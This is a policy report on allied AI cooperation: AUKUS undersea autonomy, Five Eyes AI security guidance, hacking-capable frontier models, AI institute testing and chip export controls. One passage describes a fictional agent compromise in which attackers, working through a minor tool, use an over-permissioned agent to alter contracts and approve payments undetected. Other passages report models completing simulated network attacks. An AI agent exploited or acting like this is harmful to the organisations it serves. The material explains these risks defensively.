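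Hardware is easier to share than an AI model because a supplier can hand over a finished product without revealing how it works. The engineers on Excalibur had to make an American torpedo work with a British vehicle, but the Americans did not necessarily have to explain the torpedo's guidance system. A model may be much less useful without information about its training data. Retraining also changes the model, and the new version may need new tests and a new decision on whether partners can have it.

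In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Gerald Mako describes two further difficulties. If the partners share data unevenly, their systems may behave differently in the same conditions. The three countries also certify autonomous software differently, so a test result that satisfies one may not satisfy another. Test results are themselves sensitive, because a list of the cases in which a submarine detector fails would be very useful to an enemy submarine commander.

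### The first signature project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and announced that Pillar II's first "signature project" would be payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. A payload is whatever the vehicle carries for its mission, such as a sensor or a weapon. The supporting systems let vehicles share information and work with other vessels.

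According to *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project*, a fact sheet from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the three navies want a payload from one country to work on the vehicles of the other two. They can buy different vehicles, but they will need shared technical standards and common control systems. In the first phase, each country develops a different kind of payload, which the others can buy. Later, the three will design and produce payloads together.

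Britain is to lead on three of the first payloads. One is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image. Another is an anti-submarine sensor that the vehicle can release. The third is a "non-kinetic effector", presumably a device that disrupts a target without striking it. John Healey, then UK defence secretary, promised more than £150 million for the project.

Australia is fitting payloads to its Ghost Shark and Speartooth underwater vehicles and its Bluebottle surface vessel. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Defence Ministers, 2026) lists supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines among its examples. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over the decade on uncrewed undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion on Ghost Sharks. This national budget covers more than the AUKUS project.

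The partners also held a competition for companies working on the control of undersea systems, and it drew more than 275 entries. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* lists four winners of the British part, who share £3 million.

### Has Pillar II delivered?

At the launch in Singapore, Healey admitted that "for too long with AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little" (Australia's Defence Ministers, 2026), but said this had now changed.

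Others had been making this complaint for some time. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* traces the trouble to the governments' decision to start from a list of technologies rather than from military problems. In 2022 they expanded the programme from four priority areas to eight (the six technologies plus innovation and information sharing), with little dedicated money for any of them. The same centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) is more positive. It repeats the common criticism that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem", but credits the partners with progress on export controls, procurement rules and interoperability.

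Nockels rejects the claim that Pillar II has delivered nothing, and points out that much of the work is classified. He also defends the lack of separate Pillar II contracts. He argues that innovation programmes often fail because they operate apart from the rest of the defence ministry. If a project is funded from the ordinary equipment budget, some part of the armed forces wants the result and will pay to keep it.

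That is a sensible answer about contracts, but critics can still find considerable support in the public record. In December 2023 ministers said the partners had demonstrated the sonobuoy algorithms and would deploy them. The first use on an Australian P-8A came nineteen months later, during an exercise. The ministers had hoped to have RAAIT in national programmes in 2024, but the partners were still testing it in mid-2025, and most of the achievements on Nockels's own list are tests.

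The signature project is an improvement because it has a budget and a delivery date. But Australia's first contributions will be payloads it was already considering for its own forces, so deliveries in 2027 would mainly show that the three countries can make their national equipment interchangeable. The fact sheet gives no date for the jointly designed payloads.

### Escalation under water

Critics also argue that the Pillar II partners are spreading autonomous systems among three navies before agreeing on limits to their use.

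Supervising vehicles is harder underwater than in the air because radio barely penetrates seawater and acoustic links are slow and easily disturbed. A person on shore cannot continuously supervise a vehicle at depth, so engineers let the vehicles make more decisions themselves. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that at San Diego the British company DAS showed software that lets a group of underwater vehicles divide up tasks "with less reliance on C2 orchestration", meaning fewer instructions from human command and control. DAS rightly presents this as an advantage when an enemy is jamming communications, but it also means that the vehicles have the least supervision when a mistake could have very serious consequences.

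Mako worries that an autonomous vehicle in disputed waters could misread a signal or provoke a reaction from another machine, and that the two sides could then escalate faster than their commanders can respond. It might be hard to establish afterwards whether the act was deliberate, accidental or caused by a software error. Suspicious activity around undersea cables and pipelines already makes a misjudgment more likely. Frequent software updates add to the danger if developers change the AI faster than anyone can check it.

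Some of the submarines carry nuclear missiles, which may add to the danger. A government that believes AUKUS vehicles are following its missile submarines could fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Mako reasons about how such systems would behave and does not cite an incident in which one caused a crisis. There is some evidence against his case. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines and returned it within a week. The dispute was probably easier to settle because neither side had lost a sailor. But the glider was unarmed, and an incident involving a vehicle carrying mines or a heavyweight torpedo would be more serious.

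Mako supports the signature project and wants the partners to build safeguards into it from the start. He proposes common procedures for keeping autonomous vehicles out of one another's way, rules on when they may operate without direct human oversight, and a fast channel for use after an incident. He also wants the Australian military to define when a person must intervene, and an independent body to review high-risk systems before they enter service. The three allies could do all of this among themselves, but the regional dialogue he proposes on notification and de-escalation would need countries outside AUKUS to take part.

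### Testing and human control

Supporters of the programme can reply that joint testing is itself a safeguard, because a system that three navies have tried at sea, with different equipment and data, is less likely to behave in ways its commanders don't expect. Officials tend to describe the benefit in terms of performance. Commander Paul Clark of the Australian navy said after RIMPAC that continual testing "helps us better understand how they operate in challenging conditions". At a Maritime Big Play exercise in late 2025, the partners tested about 30 systems while companies worked on the systems' weaknesses on the spot.

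This reasonably addresses the fear of malfunction, as long as the tests are hard enough. Mako also calls for more testing, with poor communications, enemy interference and contacts that are hard to identify. Testing helps less with misunderstanding between rivals, because China does not take part in the trials or see the results. The three governments also still have to decide what a vehicle is allowed to do, because trials only show its capabilities.

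There is little published material on human control, and most of it is general. The British defence ministry's release on Upavon, which Seapower reprinted as *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*, refers to a shared focus on "safe and responsible" AI. In their 2023 statement, the ministers promised that all AUKUS work will comply with each country's international legal obligations. Outside AUKUS, the three countries have also endorsed voluntary principles on military AI.

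Descriptions of particular trials are a little more specific. At Talisman Sabre, a military headquarters directed the simulated strikes, and the software on the P-8A supported the crew's decisions. Project Cutlass, the next phase after the Excalibur firing, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and address command and control, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026).

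The signature project's fact sheet promises "trilateral operational concepts" but does not specify which decisions a person must make. National rules may cover some of this, but it is less clear how they would apply to shared equipment. Operators in Australia have already controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters, and Excalibur has since fired an American torpedo. If the partners did both at once, three countries would be involved in the same shot and would need to have agreed beforehand who could authorise it.

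## Cyber agencies and AI institutes: joint guidance and joint testing

AUKUS engineers need clearances, export exemptions and classified networks before they can share a model. National cyber agencies need much less because most of their joint AI publications are advice intended for as many readers as possible. Officials below ministerial level draft a document, release it under several agencies' names and revise it when the technology changes.

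The core group is the Five Eyes: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose intelligence services have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. In four of the five countries, the national cyber agency is part of the signals intelligence service, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ. The United States divides the work between the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When AI came up, staff at these agencies had long been using secure lines to one another.

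### The joint documents

The agencies published their first major AI document in November 2023, a few weeks after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British agency, the NCSC, led the drafting with CISA, and agencies from 18 countries signed, including Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The guidelines ask developers to address security throughout an AI system's design, development, deployment and operation instead of adding it at the end. The NCSC called them the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", though neither China nor India had signed.

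Later documents are narrower, and the list of signatories changes each time.

| Date | Subject | Signatories | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems | Five Eyes | Protect the system from theft and tampering |
| May 2025 | Data for training and running AI | US, Australia, New Zealand, UK | Record where data came from and detect changes to it |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial control | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | Keep people in charge of safety and limit access to the plant |
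| By March 2026 | AI supply chains | Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Manage the risks that come with outside suppliers |
| May 2026 | AI agents | Five Eyes | Use agents only for low-risk tasks |
| May 2026 | Ingredient lists for AI software | G7 and EU | Say what a system contains |

Anyone who can alter the data a model learns from can alter its behaviour, so NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices for securing that data. It advises organisations to keep a ledger of their data's origins that allows new entries but no silent edits. They should also compute a hash for each dataset, a short code that no longer matches if someone changes the contents, and have anyone who revises the data sign the revision digitally. A company that buys a finished model should ask the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised.

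That last request is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the public web. A developer can certify that it knows of no poisoned pages, which is much weaker than certifying that there are none.

Canada joined the 2024 guidance, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely*, but did not sign the data guidance a year later. Its absence probably means little, since agencies join one document at a time. Three Asian partners joined the Five Eyes countries in issuing the supply-chain guidance, according to the Centre's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

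The strictest advice concerns agents, programs built on a language model that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. CISA (2026) released this guidance with its Five Eyes partners on 1 May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version illustrates the danger with a fictional company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To save time, the company gives the agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

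The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve actions such as deleting important records, where a mistake would do serious harm. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

The G7's cyber agencies have their own working group, where Italy and Germany negotiated a standard component list for AI systems under the Canadian and French presidencies, according to *G7* by ANSSI, the French cyber agency. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation with these lists, known as software bills of materials, can look up which of its systems contain it. In July 2026 CISA issued a similar document for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which carries the names of agencies from more than a dozen countries, this time including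 India.

### What an operator has to do

The December 2025 guidance deals with operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, dams and traffic lights. One of its instructions is to send data out of the plant to the AI system without giving the AI system a permanent way in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* also includes a fictional company that wants to predict failures in an industrial generator. Put together, the advice would have the company do roughly the following:

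1. Managers first ask whether they need AI at all, or whether established equipment would do. They set a goal, here 30 days' warning of a failure, and measures of success, such as 25 percent less downtime.
2. Engineers arrange for the plant's network to push copies of sensor readings outwards, through a one-way link if the data has to reach the business network. The AI system works on the copies.
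3. The model recommends maintenance. An engineer compares the recommendation with other evidence, perhaps a separate vibration sensor, and puts it through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes.
4. The company logs what goes into the model and what comes out. It decides beforehand how bad the results must get before the plant returns to its older automation or to manual control.
5. Staff keep up the skills to run the generator without AI, and add AI failures to their emergency plans.

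The one-way flow provides most of the security. Criminals who break into the AI supplier could steal the copied data or send a false recommendation, but they would have no open connection to the generator's controls. The engineer's check is meant to catch false recommendations.

The drawback is that the supplier cannot easily connect remotely to repair or adjust anything. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate over this requirement and to ask whether a product can run without constant contact with the vendor. A large oil company can probably insist on such a product, but a small waterworks may have to take what is on sale.

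The agencies are firmer about language models. They write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because the models can produce plausible but false answers.

### Little evidence that anyone complies

None of this guidance is binding. The industrial guidance states that every action under it is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) makes the same point about the G7's ingredient list, and contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. No inspector checks whether a power company has followed the joint advice, and the company does not have to report on it.

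The agencies do not appear to publish figures on how many organisations follow their AI guidance, and the little other public evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging. The agent guidance says that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them to low-risk tasks. In November 2026 the British agency warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The warning was about security in general, but organisations that have put off ordinary updates for years are unlikely to keep a signed ledger of their training data.

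Voluntary advice can still become a formal standard. Britain built a code of practice on the 2023 guidelines, and the European standards body ETSI then turned it into a technical standard, which the December 2025 guidance recommends to operators. Buyers can write a standard into contracts, and auditors can test against it. The G7 list could follow the same path if large customers start refusing software that comes without one, but it is not yet clear whether they will.

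### Models that can hack

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access a month later, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership in which companies use the model to find and repair flaws.

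Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that no model had previously completed. Mythos did so in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations. The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate.

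Allied governments responded together mainly by issuing a warning. On 22 June 2026, a date given by the NSA, the heads of six agencies from the five countries published a joint statement addressed to company boards. They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Five Eyes cyber security agencies then listed five things to do:

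- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install security updates faster
- replace software that no longer gets updates
- tighten control over who can log in to what
- rehearse for a break-in

The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. It is still sensible, because an AI that finds flaws quickly does the most damage where known flaws go unpatched for months. But the agencies offered no new money, tools or obligations. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to Canadian organisations.

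The statement also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. Ten days earlier, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying. Two American agencies thus joined their allies in telling defenders to adopt AI while another part of the US government was keeping some of the best defensive tools from those allies.

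Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, was open to the public worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic also began arranging with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some abroad.

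Early access for allied defenders has therefore depended on the companies and on Washington. In April, OpenAI briefed Five Eyes governments on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). According to NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, New Zealand's agency said in June that it was using frontier models and working with their providers, but it did not say which ones.

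The EU was worse off. In May it had held several meetings with Anthropic but no direct talks on access to Mythos, while OpenAI offered its own model, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*. Anthropic made the EU an offer in early June, but the American order cancelled it within days. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington.

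There is a real argument for limiting access to a small group, since a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, and each new group of users is another chance for a leak. But Chatham House points out that excluding allies and their testing institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. It also doubts that restrictions can fully stop the technology from spreading, and this doubt has some support, as OpenAI's model came close to the first Mythos within weeks. G7 governments have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable systems, which would help its members but probably widen the gap with everyone else.

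Governments have shared less of their testing. The results on Mythos came from the British institute alone, and the cyber agencies have not published a joint assessment of the model. Britain has also begun trying frontier models on its own government's defences. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that it is doing so because a high score in an artificial test does not always mean a model will help on a live network. Allies may well be exchanging such findings privately.

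The five countries do not always publish together on AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* lists agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but none from the United States. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. No ally signed the accusation, possibly because the alleged victims were American firms.

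### The network of AI institutes

Cyber agencies protect networks, while the newer government AI institutes study the models themselves. In November 2024, ten of these institutes met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which served as the first chair.

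The members wanted to trust one another's test results. If Japan's institute finds a model safe and France's finds it dangerous, both need to know whether they disagree about the model or ran the test differently. The network has held three joint testing exercises to address this problem.

For the first joint exercise, completed in time for the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. Minor differences in method affected the scores, so two laboratories acting in good faith could report different results for the same model.

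Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. Participants tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge was not always a reliable substitute for the human reviewers. These findings matter to a government whose citizens will use a model its developers tested mainly in English.

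The third exercise, in mid-2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The participants drew their tasks from public collections and concentrated on how to run such tests, not on ranking models. Agents are awkward to test because a failure can have several causes. An agent that does not complete a hacking task may lack the skill, have used up its allotted computing power, or have been given a broken tool. Testers have to read the record of its actions to tell which.

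The hacking tests are the closest the network's joint exercises have come to national security. Using public tasks let all the members, Kenya as well as Britain, take part without revealing anything secret. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon is harder to do jointly, since the test questions may themselves be dangerous and the testers may need classified knowledge. Britain and the United States did that kind of work as a pair in late 2024, when their institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, looking at biology as well as hacking.

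The network changed its name for political reasons. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute. The Trump administration, which disliked the language of "safety", renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the joint exercises fairly well. The United States remained a member, though the published reports on the second and third exercises do not list it among the participants.

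The network has no power over companies, so it cannot demand access to a model or delay a release. A member that learns something alarming must act under its own law. The network's achievements so far are in testing methods. Governments probably need this work before they can rely on one another's findings in a crisis.

### The UN's cyber track

All states, including those the Five Eyes regularly accuse of hacking them, can take part in the UN's discussions of cyber security. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online. For example, states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's computer emergency teams, and they should report software vulnerabilities responsibly. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the norms. They are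 political commitments, and no body checks whether states keep them.

A working group open to all UN members took up the subject in 2021 and finished in July 2025 with a report adopted by consensus. The states agreed to replace the group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its organisational meeting in March 2026. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, and it has a yearly plenary, one thematic group for particular security problems and another for helping states build up their defences. A permanent body is an improvement because states no longer have to renegotiate every few years whether to hold the talks.

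The working group treated AI as one item on a long list of threats. In its reports, states noted that AI could make attacks faster and better aimed, that it could also help defenders, and that AI systems and their training data need protection. They did not adopt a norm specific to AI. The existing norms apply whatever tool an attacker uses, so a state that uses an AI agent to disable a hospital violates the same norm as one that employs human hackers. The norms are less clear about what a government must do when it learns that its companies have built a model like Mythos.

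Nobody would expect the UN body to circulate the details of a newly found software flaw. Attackers could use them until the software's maker has issued a repair and customers have installed it, and some of those attackers work for governments that take part in the body. Sharing how an agency detected an intrusion would also show the intruder what to avoid next time. The Five Eyes can exchange this information because they have decades of practice in protecting one another's secrets.

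Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of contacts that states can use without trusting each other. More than a hundred states have supplied names, so an official who traces an attack to servers in another country can find the right person to call. That person may deny everything, but a small state with no intelligence partners at least has someone to ask.

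## Pax Silica and the US-India technology initiative

Cyber agencies can share their advice with everyone, but advanced AI chips are scarce and a handful of companies control the supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Chipmakers also need gallium and other minerals that come mostly from China. A government that controls one of these steps can cut off a rival or decide which partners to supply first.

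The United States has restricted the chips China can buy since 2022, and since December 2025 it has gathered partners into a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. It has also run a separate technology initiative with India since 2023. Washington is asking its partners to build their industries around American technology while it keeps changing the rules on how much of that technology they can have.

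### From chip bans to country tiers

The first Trump administration set out to keep China several generations behind in chipmaking, and Biden continued the policy, according to Calcara and Meyers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

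BIS bases many of its limits on "total processing performance", or TPP. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Because the limits are numerical, Nvidia could design weaker chips, such as the H20, that fell below them.

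A chip ban achieves little if the target can make its own chips, so Washington also pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales, over the company's objections. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. The Biden administration then sought European controls on the parts inside the machines, which would have affected the German manufacturers Zeiss and Trumpf and the chemical producer BASF. The pressure has continued. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), one bill before the US Senate in November 2026 would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

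Chinese companies could still obtain American chips through third countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to close that route worldwide with the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost no chips. Most of the world was in the middle tier, with stricter licensing and a cap on imports, equal to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 for buyers without special authorisation.

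The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the restriction applied at first to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

Ten EU members were in the top tier, and the other seventeen were in the middle tier. American officials said the tiers reflected how well a country could prevent smuggling. Goods are supposed to move freely within the EU, but a company in Germany might have needed American permission to send its chips to a data centre in Poland. India was also in the middle tier, two years after it started a technology partnership with the same administration.

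In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Calcara and Meyers point out that the bureau did not mention the harm to allies.

It also left a gap, because BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months and it was unclear which older restrictions still applied. Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the confusion to buy top Nvidia chips without licences, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they were, and that this requirement predated the diffusion rule. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes a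 pattern of "leakage and patching" that goes back to 2022.

### Chips for a fee

The Trump administration closed some routes for chips to reach China while opening others. In 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again, reportedly for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200 for a 25 percent fee. This was a much larger concession, because the H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about six times that of the H20.

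BIS wrote the new policy into its regulations in January 2026. It now considers such licences case by case, rather than presuming that it will refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that there are enough chips for American buyers, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who will use them, including remotely.

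The conditions make some sense as security measures, but the fee does not. If a chip is dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. The commercial aims that Calcara and Meyers see in American export policy better explain the fee.

### The rules of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in another country and training its model over the internet. The old controls applied to physical shipments and did not clearly cover this.

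Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the dispute, is a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case also drew scrutiny to the ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

On 16 November BIS filed a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said it was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual arrangement for a Commerce Department regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

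1. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s.
3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings.
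4. A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch serious training. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators. Training one large model that way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model would work well enough.

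BIS also finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. But it brought back part of the old approach by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can, which suggests that industrial policy played some part too.

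### What Pax Silica's members signed

Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the coalition in Washington on 12 December 2025 with six other governments. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the American statement that this was the first time countries had organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as "shared strategic assets".

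The *Pax Silica Declaration*, whose main text is a little over a page long, does not name China. The signatories say that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and turning to suppliers with fair market practices. They encourage joint work in areas including mineral refining, energy, data centres and frontier models. They also say they understand the importance of cooperating on enforcement to protect sensitive technology.

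None of this is legally binding. The text contains no list of goods to control, no budget and no complaints procedure. The most important promise for smaller members is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners, but each government can decide how much effort to make.

By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Published accounts identify 23 of the 25 signatories. They include Hudson Institute (2026) on the early joiners and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* on the later ones.

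| Signed | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| Around the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, supports the principles through its own joint statement but is not a signatory. Estonia signed the AI opportunity text in June and became an observer, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Pax Silica began as a small group of countries with advanced technology industries, but it now has enough members to be plurilateral.

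### Why the EU came late

The EU attended the launch as a guest but did not join for six months, while Sweden and Greece signed individually. In April 2026, Calcara and Meyers could not tell how far the EU's absence was the US's choice. American officials may have disliked the EU's regulation of AI, or preferred to deal with European governments one at a time. The Netherlands, which the US particularly wanted because of ASML, hesitated to join an American-led project that bypassed the EU.

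The member states disagreed about whether the EU should join. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. France and several others worried about the EU's freedom to regulate, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact "colonisation". The timing was also awkward, because two weeks earlier the European Commission had presented plans to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, including American technology.

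To win over the doubters, the Commission promised to consult the member states before each meeting and report back afterwards. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, it gave written assurances that the declaration would not be binding or limit the EU's power to regulate, and would leave European export controls and investment screening unchanged. The Commission also said it would ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. It signed the declaration in June, according to its announcement on the 25th, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

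These conditions allowed the EU to sign, but they also rule out most of the useful things a chip coalition might do. The Commission can discuss supply chains with the other members, but it has given them no new say over ASML's exports. The old US-EU council, by contrast, had a working group on export controls.

### Money, cargo and a hub in the Philippines

Pax Silica has been quicker to make announcements than to finish projects. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

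At a Washington summit in June, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) also reported plans for a training programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School.

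In August the State Department invited bids for a related "Silicon Highway", which would start in Panama and could receive up to $50 million. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof of what a consignment contains, and software would flag discrepancies among cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Inspectors could concentrate on suspicious cargo and let the rest through faster. Such a system could help catch smuggled chips, though a company the software wrongly marks as risky would need a way to appeal. Bidders had about a week to apply, and the public listing showed total funding of $0. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no record of an award, though one may have been made.

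The largest physical project is a manufacturing and data hub at New Clark City in the Philippines, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields. The government estimates it would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes protests by tens of thousands of people and an opposition network of more than 70 organisations. Critics say the hub would strain local water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

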